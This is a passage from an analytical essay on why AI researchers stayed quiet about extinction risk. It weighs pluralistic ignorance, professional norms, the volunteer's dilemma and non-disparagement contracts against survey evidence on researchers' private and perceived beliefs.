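Researchers could also stay silent without misjudging their colleagues. Grosz considers a student who suspends judgement about whether the rest of the class has understood, but doesn't ask a question in case they have. Grosz doesn't count this as pluralistic ignorance, since the student has no false belief about the others. But the same uncertainty could keep a cautious researcher quiet for just as long.

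Where people do misjudge each other, the mistake can last for years. Merdes cites a study of Israel before the 1992 election, which found that voters were privately becoming more willing to give up territory while their impression of public opinion hardly changed. They then learned what others thought from the result of the secret ballot. *'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2025) reports clear support from a laboratory experiment for the view that uncertainty about other people's preferences keeps bad social norms going. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) models how people's misperceptions of each other change and finds that the speed depends on how strict a culture's norms are. A few honest statements may not correct these misperceptions, since Hansen showed in 2012 that pluralistic ignorance can survive even when some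 members of a group announce what they believe.

### The smoke experiment and the missing fire alarm

Much of the debate about pluralistic ignorance and AI goes back to an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

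Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in more than 98% of groups. Someone did in only three of the eight (38%). Only one of the 24 participants reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. If group members acted independently, the 38% rate implies that each had about a 15% chance of reporting the smoke, not much higher than for students sitting with actors.

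In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this result to AI. He attributed the result to pluralistic ignorance. People don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while checking how others react, and the others do the same.

Yudkowsky thought this also explains what fire alarms are for. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that nothing would do the same for AGI, because people could always dispute the warning signs. Even experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Anyone who waited until it was respectable to worry about AGI would therefore wait too long.

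Yudkowsky was mainly arguing against delaying work on AGI safety, not explaining why researchers said so little in public. But he was also the audience member who challenged the conference panel, and he thought the panellists said AGI was far off largely because it was the socially approved thing to say.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, tentatively accepted that people are less cautious when others might judge them for being afraid. But she doubted that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang while the smoke came in. A person who was alone jumped up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She also argued that if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that everybody else now thinks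 it is acceptable to leave, so the alarm doesn't create the common knowledge that Yudkowsky described.

Grace also argued that groups often respond to danger without a single decisive alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few people who went looking for evidence, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. A few scientists' worries about recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources, grew and led to the Asilomar conference on their safety, despite continued opposition from other scientists. Climate change has also caused widespread concern without a single event that made everyone take it seriously.

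In her view, embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. Someone casually asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes it a little easier for the next person to sound worried.

Suppose one of the ten researchers at the seminar speaks up anyway. The others now know of one alarmed colleague, but they put the chance that at least three are alarmed at only 40%, so they stay silent. If a second person speaks, that chance rises to 72%, and everyone else joins in. Two people willing to risk embarrassment are enough to end the silence, even without an alarm or any new evidence about AI.

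Grace's critics replied that most risks may come without an alarm, but that this is a serious problem. They pointed to Covid-19, global warming, and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters as cases where people failed to act adequately in time. Grace's examples show that a group can respond to a risk without an alarm, but not that it usually responds soon enough. The critics' examples don't settle the question either, because embarrassment was at most one of many causes of those failures.

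The rerun is also weaker evidence against alarms than it looks, because the actors were told not to react. Real companions might have got up when they heard the alarm, or at least looked uneasy. The rerun shows that an alarm may not be enough when everyone else ignores it.

Grace also used AI as an example. She noted that most machine-learning researchers agreed there was a serious risk even though there had been no alarm. One reader objected that giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome isn't the same as agreeing that the risk is serious. Even if it were, the researchers answered in confidential surveys, so they could have been privately worried and still afraid to say so in public, as Yudkowsky's account would predict.

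### Hidden worry or a sincere change of mind

Yudkowsky assumed that many of the people in the smoky room were worried and hid it. As Grace notes, Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people with relaxed companions don't see the smoke as a possible danger. Participants who stayed in the room reportedly said they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. If they were telling the truth, they were not in pluralistic ignorance, because they had no private worry to hide. They had concluded from other people's calm that there was no danger, much as Carol does, though they did not decide one after another.

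The participants' later accounts can't settle the question, because people who sat in a smoky room and did nothing have an obvious reason to say they weren't worried. Yudkowsky thought that even honest answers could be wrong, because people mistake their unease about looking foolish for doubt about whether there is a fire. He argued that if they really held back because a fire seemed unlikely, they would hesitate even more at an alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. But this argument works only if people readily leave when an alarm rings, and Grace's examples suggest that they often don't.

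A third possibility is that people in the room were uneasy but unsure whether there was a fire. *Pluralistic ignorance in the bystander effect* (Rendsvig, 2014) compares three models of how people respond to an emergency, only one of which fits the experimental results reasonably well. In that model, people who are in doubt watch the others before deciding what to do. If everyone does this at once, they all see people doing nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong. In the filmed rerun, one woman said that she had been looking for even the slightest reaction from somebody else. People like her can end up doing nothing, even without fear of embarrassment, if they forget that the others may be waiting too.

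Some participants may also have stayed put because they hoped someone else would deal with the problem first. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists this diffusion of responsibility as one of the main causes of inaction in groups. It can happen even when nobody misreads the others. A researcher could likewise be worried, know that colleagues are worried too, and leave it to them to speak.

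The experimenters could have told these explanations apart only by asking each participant privately, while the smoke was still coming in, how likely a fire was and what the others thought. People in pluralistic ignorance would have said that they were worried but the others were not.

Confidential surveys have asked AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is. The answers Bensinger cited are easier to explain if researchers were hiding their worry than if they had persuaded themselves there was nothing to fear. But the answers don't rule out a cascade if researchers speak only when they think a catastrophe is very likely.

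The comparison with the smoky room has another weakness. Strangers filling in questionnaires have only a few minutes to work out what the others think, while researchers know one another for years and can talk in private, so they have far more chances to discover that their colleagues are worried. They also have more time to change their own minds. Prentice and Miller found evidence that male students at Princeton responded to the gap between their own attitudes and the apparent norm by becoming more comfortable with drinking. If worried researchers did something similar, some would eventually share the calm they had wrongly attributed to their colleagues, and a later survey would find little hidden worry.

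## Professional norms and the private cost of speaking

Suppose somebody gave the ten alarmed researchers at the seminar the results of a confidential survey. Each would learn that the other nine were alarmed too, and their pluralistic ignorance would end. They might still say nothing in public if they all think that a serious scientist doesn't predict the end of the world without data. A professional norm like this can keep people silent even when they know what their colleagues believe.

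### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what people know, expect and prefer. The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, sets out the conditions. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough of its members:

1. know that the rule exists and which situations it covers, and
2. prefer to follow it, on condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to follow it too.

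Some people follow a professional norm only if they think their colleagues may punish them for breaking it or reward them for following it. Others follow it simply because they accept that their colleagues are entitled to expect it of them. The punishments are informal and range from gossip to ostracism.

A norm differs from a personal principle in that people follow it only while others expect them to. A researcher who avoids speculating about catastrophe because of a norm would start talking as soon as colleagues stopped minding, while one acting on principle would refuse even if every colleague did it. Norms also differ from reputational herding, in which researchers copy earlier choices to look competent. Someone who follows a norm wants to behave as others expect, and may not care who turns out to be right about AI.

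A professional norm about public warnings concerns conduct, so researchers can accept it whatever they believe about the risk. Suppose 70% of a field worries about catastrophe and 60% thinks it unprofessional to warn the public without firm data. At least 30% must then hold both views. Everyone could know these figures and still keep quiet, so the silence wouldn't require anyone to misjudge what their colleagues think.

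Norms and pluralistic ignorance can also occur together. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one because they believe that enough people think they should. If they don't know how many other women dislike it, each may take other women's veils as evidence of religious conviction. Learning how many dislike it might then end the practice, though it would not if enough people really did insist on the veil.

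A norm, like pluralistic ignorance, can work without a sequence of choices or any private evidence, but it doesn't require researchers to infer a colleague's views on AI from their silence. Researchers do have to believe that most of their colleagues follow the norm, but a doctoral student can learn that from how a supervisor reacts to the one person who breaks it.

### The rules proposed for AI research

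People who think professional norms kept AI researchers quiet mainly point to three: don't speculate beyond the data, don't sound like science fiction, and don't attack the field. Bensinger's 2022 account touches on all of them. He wrote that most scientists are unused to forecasting technology or holding back research because of its long-term effects, and that they work by established routines and don't act on an argument merely because it seems sound. He thought advocates of caution keep citing the Asilomar conference partly because scientists so rarely do anything like it. Researchers who do find such arguments natural often feel alone because no institution supports them.

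He also described a conflict between two ways of seeking respect. Researchers want to present AI as important and to sound sober, but he thought it impossible to speak concretely about the technology's future without sounding like science fiction. So they argue about whether "AGI" is the right word, talk of curing cancer without saying how AI would do it, or put the largest effects off to an unspecified "someday".

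These habits resemble a kind of norm evasion that Bicchieri describes, in which people avoid situations where a norm would apply. Her example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were short of food. The Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help, which the roof's owner would later have to repay. An observer would have seen nobody keep or break the rule about repaying favours, although it shaped how the Ik behaved.

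A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* worked early in their career at the AI laboratory of a large technology company, in a group whose research had little to do with AGI. They report that mentioning AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. It distracted people from their work, and it was rude because it implied that something they cared about was harmful. It also lowered the speaker's status, since colleagues associated the topic with an online community whose politics they disliked.

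Both accounts are testimony and have weaknesses. Bensinger worked at a research institute that already took the danger very seriously, so he was likely to find the field too quiet, and he was observing it from outside. The commenter was an insider, but described one group at one company and imagined what colleagues were thinking instead of reporting what they said. The complaint about distraction may have had nothing to do with AI risk, since the colleagues might have been just as impatient with a long lunchtime argument about the foundations of mathematics.

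Another commenter quotes an essay that traces the dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Talk of AGI came to sound like talk of nuclear fusion, another field with a long record of broken promises. This origin fits well with Bicchieri's theory, which limits the term "social norm" to situations where people's interests conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. A researcher who makes a bold prediction gets attention, but the whole field loses credibility if the prediction fails.

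But a rule with that purpose should restrain optimists as much as pessimists. If researchers frowned on warnings of extinction and not on promises to cure cancer, they were objecting to something other than speculation. Bensinger's list suggests they did treat the two differently, although he notes that people kept even hopeful predictions vague.

Some academics seem to have disapproved of the people who raised AI risk. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, says academics are suspicious of the AI safety community in the way one is suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who found the arguments interesting could still have avoided them for fear of looking like a convert. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which quotes Saphra, also reports that safety has become a very popular subject in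 computer science departments.

### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate science offers better evidence that professional norms can keep experts from saying what they think. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen recalled testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California. Their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not, although he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in conversation and by email.

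Hansen thought scientists had learned from what happened to John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate. Scientists who called Mercer alarmist came across as more authoritative, and in Hansen's view those who played down the danger got research money more easily. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized specific parts of that paper. The lost funding is an identifiable penalty, though the department may simply have thought the science was poor.

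Hansen's most useful evidence comes from a conference in the late 1980s, held after he had told Congress that human-made warming was under way. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there, but they were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". They thought their colleagues mostly agreed with Hansen, so they were not in pluralistic ignorance. Still, a few remarks to a journalist don't establish what a whole profession expected, and Hansen conceded that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

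Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for signs of reticence in climate scientists' forecasts. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's first report had overestimated warming, but they found that later forecasts were mostly accurate or too low. They proposed that scientists "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists who feared only being wrong would have no reason to underestimate more often than they overestimate.

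The group also interviewed scientists who had worked on the assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that the scientists' own best guesses were more pessimistic than the published ones for many of the IPCC's scenarios. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist, thought that industry's attacks on the lead author of a chapter in the 1995 report had made later contributors more cautious.

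Scientists had also seen colleagues attacked for raising a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story to tell. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for not being dramatic enough.

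Most of this pressure came from outside science. Brysse and colleagues use the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs to show that scientists also restrain themselves without it. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea, and one palaeontologist in the debate wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation was least astonishing. But those geologists seem to have sincerely doubted the impact. A habit of demanding extra evidence for dramatic claims changes what scientists privately believe as well as what they say. If AI researchers had the same habit, they would report less worry in a confidential survey, leaving a smaller gap between their private and public views to explain. Shanklin's remark is more direct evidence of a norm of silence, because he was describing scientists who published something milder than what they believed.

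The comparison with AI has other limits. Climate scientists published a great deal about warming, so their reticence affected only how severe they said it would be. The IPCC also has to reach a consensus, which tends to remove extreme estimates. Its 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 but left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because the panel considered the available models unreliable. Low forecasts can also have causes other than reticence, such as a climate that changes faster than models based on its past behaviour predict. And measurements eventually showed which climate forecasts were too low, but no measurement yet shows how far AI researchers have understated or overstated the risk of extinction.

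### Enforcing a rule to look sincere

*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) argues that a norm most people privately dislike is easy to break if they merely obey it and wrongly believe that others would punish a breach. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, for example, a child laughs at the naked emperor and the pretence collapses. A norm lasts much longer if people who dislike it really do punish those who break it.

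People who privately doubt a norm may still enforce it to prove that they are sincere. True believers despise people who comply only to fit in. Pretenders tend to overestimate how easily others can see through them, so they look for a way to appear genuine, and criticising someone else is an easy one. Centola and colleagues give an example from academic life in which a scholar's admirers privately can't understand the work, so they ridicule colleagues who fail to see its brilliance. This frightens others into admiring it too.

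A computer model tests when such a norm could spread. A few of the simulated people are true believers who always comply. The rest privately oppose the norm with some strength *S* between 0 and 1. An opponent complies if the share of their neighbours who press for compliance, minus the share who press for defiance, is greater than *S*. Under pressure, opponents may also start to press others to comply. This is a form of preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view other than one's own because of social pressure.

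Suppose ten true believers among a thousand people enforce the norm, and everyone else opposes it with an *S* of 0.3. If everyone can see everyone, the believers exert a pressure of only about 0.01, and no opponent gives in. But if each person sees only eight neighbours, someone with three believers among them faces a pressure of 0.375 and complies. If that person then starts to enforce the norm, the pressure on their other neighbours rises. Centola and colleagues found that a highly unpopular norm could spread this way from a local cluster, but never in a fully connected network. To their surprise, adding true believers or links between distant people made the norm less likely to spread.

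This could explain why some AI researchers ridiculed talk of extinction instead of ignoring it. A researcher with private doubts might mock "doomers" to avoid looking like one. The model also suggests that such a norm would take hold more easily in a field of small, separate research groups than in one where everyone follows everyone else online. But nobody has shown that the researchers who dismissed the risk were secretly worried. Centola and colleagues used simulation partly because it may be nearly impossible to find convincing evidence that a norm's supporters are pretending. Without such evidence, the simplest explanation for a researcher's public dismissal of the risk is that the researcher meant it.

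### Leaving the warning to someone else

Even if no colleague disapproves, speaking takes time away from research and may bring hostile emails or unwanted calls from journalists. If one warning is enough, each worried researcher would prefer somebody else to give it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

In his game, *N* people decide at the same time whether to volunteer. Everyone receives a benefit *b* if at least one person does, and each volunteer pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A volunteer therefore ends up with *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who holds back receives *b* unless all the others hold back too. If each person holds back with probability *q*, that is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In the equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, volunteering and holding back are worth the same, so

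*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The chance that nobody volunteers is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If speaking harms a researcher a fifth as much as the warning benefits each researcher, *c*/*b* is 0.2.

| Number of researchers | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A group of ten is therefore about four times as likely to stay silent as a pair. Everyone in the group already knows that the warning is worth giving, so unlike Ann, who waited to learn from Bob, these researchers hold back only to avoid the personal consequences of speaking.

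The dilemma is a weak explanation of total silence, because the chance that nobody speaks never rises above *c*/*b*, however large the field is. If researchers faced the same choice every year and used the same strategy each time, the chance of five silent years in a row would be about 0.03% when *c*/*b* is 0.2. Even if *c*/*b* were 0.8, it would be only about a third.

The dilemma better explains why most of a field would stay quiet after a few people had spoken. Some people, including Yudkowsky, warned publicly about AI throughout the period. A worried researcher could have decided that others had already given the warning and that repeating it would take time and achieve little. That reasoning would have been wrong if the public needed to hear from many researchers, or from more established ones, before taking the danger seriously.

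### Contracts and legal protection

Some people had signed contracts that limited what they could say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

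These agreements differ from social norms because a company can try to enforce a contract whatever its employees' colleagues think. They also made silence harder to interpret. If former employees could not even mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether they were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

Other contracts restrict what people can share rather than whether they can criticise. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that someone who makes an important discovery about controlling AI while working at a company may be under a strict agreement not to take it elsewhere. A researcher in that position could still voice concern, but might be unable to share the evidence that would persuade other experts.

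In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which suggests they expected that speaking openly would harm them.

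California has since filled part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports made to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, so it does not protect a warning given to a newspaper or at a conference. From August 2026, the European Union's existing whistleblower protections also cover people who report breaches of its AI Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would also protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

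Contracts can explain little of the earlier silence. Most machine-learning researchers never worked for OpenAI, and university professors had no such agreement to sign. Bensinger also thought that money explained only a small part of the silence, since researchers could have said far more about AGI without coming close to losing their jobs, and many could easily have found new ones.

### Evidence that speaking was punished

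The main objection to explaining the silence by a norm is that a norm could explain almost any silence. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, observers usually see only that people don't do it. They can't tell whether the norm is the reason unless they find out what those people believe and expect. An AI researcher who says nothing about extinction might be obeying a norm, or might have no interest in the subject. Inferring the norm from the silence and then using it to explain the silence is circular. Adding that the punishment must have been too subtle to notice doesn't help, because the same could be said of a norm that didn't exist.

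The explanation therefore needs evidence of punishment other than the silence itself. OpenAI's agreements are the best-documented example because the financial penalty for criticism was written down, but they applied only to people leaving the company. For the rest of the field, the evidence is mostly recollections like the lunchtime story.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes publicly censure colleagues whose conduct they think irresponsible. In 2022 the computer scientist Percy Liang and many others signed a letter condemning Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on posts from a hate-filled section of the website 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there without revealing that a bot had written them. The commenter who told the lunchtime story cites the letter to show which problems the field regards as its own responsibility. A similar letter against someone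 who had warned of extinction would be strong evidence for a norm of silence, but neither Bensinger nor the commenter cites one.

The same commenter also describes censoring themselves. They had an idea for persuading engineers to take AI risk seriously, but kept it to themselves because it was unpopular and they lacked the "social capital" to risk posting it. They feared the disapproval of LessWrong readers, many of whom were very worried about AI. When asked, the commenter added that they had since come to think that expressing the idea badly could do harm. So even someone explaining their own silence may give both a social reason and a sincere one, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

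Another commenter's observation is also evidence against a strong norm. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders or leaders who were among the first people to take AI risk seriously. Those people still raised money and hired excellent researchers. A defender of the norm explanation can reply that people with money or eminence can withstand disapproval that would ruin a doctoral student's job prospects. That reply makes the explanation easier to test, because it implies that the penalties fell mainly on junior researchers, who would have spoken more freely once they had secure jobs.

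Experimenters could test for the penalty directly by sending hiring committees pairs of applications, identical except that one includes a paragraph about catastrophic risk, and comparing the responses. Based on Bicchieri's definition, they could also tell some AI researchers that their colleagues would not mind a public warning, and see whether those researchers become more willing to give one. If they did not, their silence would need another explanation, even if the hiring committees did penalise the paragraph.

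## What surveys show about researchers' beliefs and their beliefs about each other

Each explanation of the silence implies something different about what quiet researchers would say in confidence. In this table, "worried" means thinking the risk is high enough to justify a public warning.

| Explanation | Own view | View of colleagues | Expected result of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade on silence | not worried, after counting others' silence as evidence | knows that many are copying | no penalty |
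| Pluralistic ignorance | worried | wrongly thinks most are calm | embarrassment |
| Professional norm or private cost | worried | may be right about them | a penalty |
| No suppressed view | not worried, on their own judgement | may be right about them | makes no difference |

A survey that asks only about the risk can't distinguish the first explanation from the last. Carol, whose estimate fell from 70% to 43% because two colleagues stayed silent, would give the same answer as a researcher who had reached 43% alone. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking what each would think without knowing their colleagues' views. Carol would say 70%, and the other researcher would still say 43%.

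Nor can a question about the risk separate pluralistic ignorance from a norm, since both predict worry. That takes a question about second-order beliefs.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The best evidence on what AI researchers think their colleagues believe comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The survey asked people whether they agreed with a series of contentious statements, and then what share of active NLP researchers they thought would agree. "Active" meant having co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (5%) completed the survey.

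For each prediction, respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues treated each choice as the midpoint of its range and averaged the results.

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
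| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world on balance | 71% | 87% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other relevant sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

The first row is evidence against pluralistic ignorance. On average, respondents did not underestimate how many of their colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible. Those who thought so were also a minority, whereas pluralistic ignorance requires most of the group to share the hidden view. A majority did call AGI an important concern, but respondents predicted, on average, that a majority would. That statement is also a poor measure of worry, since someone excited about AGI could agree with it as readily as someone afraid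 of it.

Respondents were badly wrong about each other on some other subjects. They expected nearly half of their colleagues to believe that scaling would solve almost everything, but only 17% did. They also thought their colleagues were more pessimistic about the field's future impact than they were, the opposite of what one would expect from pluralistic ignorance about AI risk. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have been overrepresented in the public discussion.

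Guessing may explain part of the contrast between the accurate and inaccurate predictions. Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure may guess near 50%. Across the agree-or-disagree statements, average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. The largest errors were therefore likely to be on statements that nearly everyone accepted or rejected. On the importance of AGI, which split the field 58 to 42, even guesses near 50% would have produced a fairly accurate average.

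The prediction about catastrophe is harder to dismiss, because 37% was among the lowest averages in the survey. If half the respondents had guessed 50%, the other half must have predicted 24% on average, well below the true figure of 36%. But so much guessing seems unlikely, because only about a quarter of respondents said they were slightly confident or not at all confident in their predictions. If all of those people guessed 50%, the rest predicted about 32% on average, which is still close to the true figure.

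An average prediction can also be accurate when individual predictions are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Respondents predicted, on average, that 35% would agree that governments should regulate NLP. Actual agreement was 41%, but 31% of respondents had predicted less than 20%. Across the whole survey, individual predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

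The most important question for pluralistic ignorance is whether the worried respondents underestimated how many others shared their view. If everyone who thought a catastrophe plausible had predicted that 20% of respondents would call it plausible, and everyone else had predicted 47%, the average prediction would still have been 37%. Yet all the worried respondents would have believed they were in a much smaller minority than they were.

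The sample may have affected the comparison too. Respondents predicted the views of all active NLP researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the views of researchers who took part. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, their true share of the field was below 36% and the predictions were too high. If they were less likely to, the field was more worried than respondents realised. Michael and colleagues recruited heavily through Twitter and their own networks. Of the respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association.

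The wording is also ambiguous. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Some respondents said they would have agreed with a comparison less extreme than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Michael and colleagues also warn that the answers fall somewhere between sincere beliefs and "signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to. Even confidential answers may therefore not purely reflect private beliefs.

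Two of the other explanations could hold even if researchers judged each other's beliefs accurately. A researcher who knew that a third of the field thought a catastrophe plausible could still expect colleagues to punish anyone who said so publicly. A researcher in a cascade could also know this, just as Dan did not take Carol's silence to mean she was unworried.

### A 5% chance of extinction

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has asked researchers more directly about extinction. Its newest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey is still a standard reference. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one of its questions to 241 language models and compared their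 answers with the human answers from 2023.

That question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

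Researchers held these views before 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the surveys, reports that the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, when they said little about the subject in public.

AI Impacts did not ask respondents how high a probability would justify a public warning. If their threshold was 10%, a cascade can't explain the silence of anyone in the 38–51% who gave a probability at least that high. If it was 30%, many of the same people could have kept quiet because they sincerely thought the risk was too low to justify a warning.

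In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if their expertise gave them special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a single probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and excludes the views of people who would describe the risks in other terms.

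Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. One narrower version of the extinction question had a median of 10%, although the broader version, which includes everything the narrower one does, had a median of only 5%. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not expect an even chance of automating every occupation until 2116. She argues that even rough guesses are informative, because people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. That defence is reasonable for explaining the silence, because people can keep a belief to themselves even if it is mistaken or inconsistent.

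The low response rate is a more serious problem. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. If half of the participants gave a probability of 5% or more, that half made up only 7% or 8% of everyone contacted. The researchers who did not respond might have been much less worried.

AI Impacts took several steps to avoid attracting mainly worried people, such as describing the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have been responsible for the result.

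Another criticism is that people say "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were invited to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than other researchers', which would be odd if careful thought greatly lowered people's estimates.

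Her check on response bias makes it harder to use the surveys as evidence of hidden worry. The group who had thought least about the subject included people who could not remember thinking about it at all. These people may have sincerely believed the 5% they wrote down, but they can't have spent years concealing that belief, and they may have formed it only when they answered the survey.

### What worries researchers most

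In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. This is the survey that Karanam, one of the team, drew on.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
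| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The categories may make concern about existential risk look somewhat rarer than it was. The team counted answers about making sure that AI shares human interests under alignment and control, even if the respondent feared extinction. It also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five categories together come to 12%, so nearly nine in ten researchers named something else. The share concerned about existential risk was probably lower than 12%, because some answers fell into more than one category and many had nothing to do with extinction.

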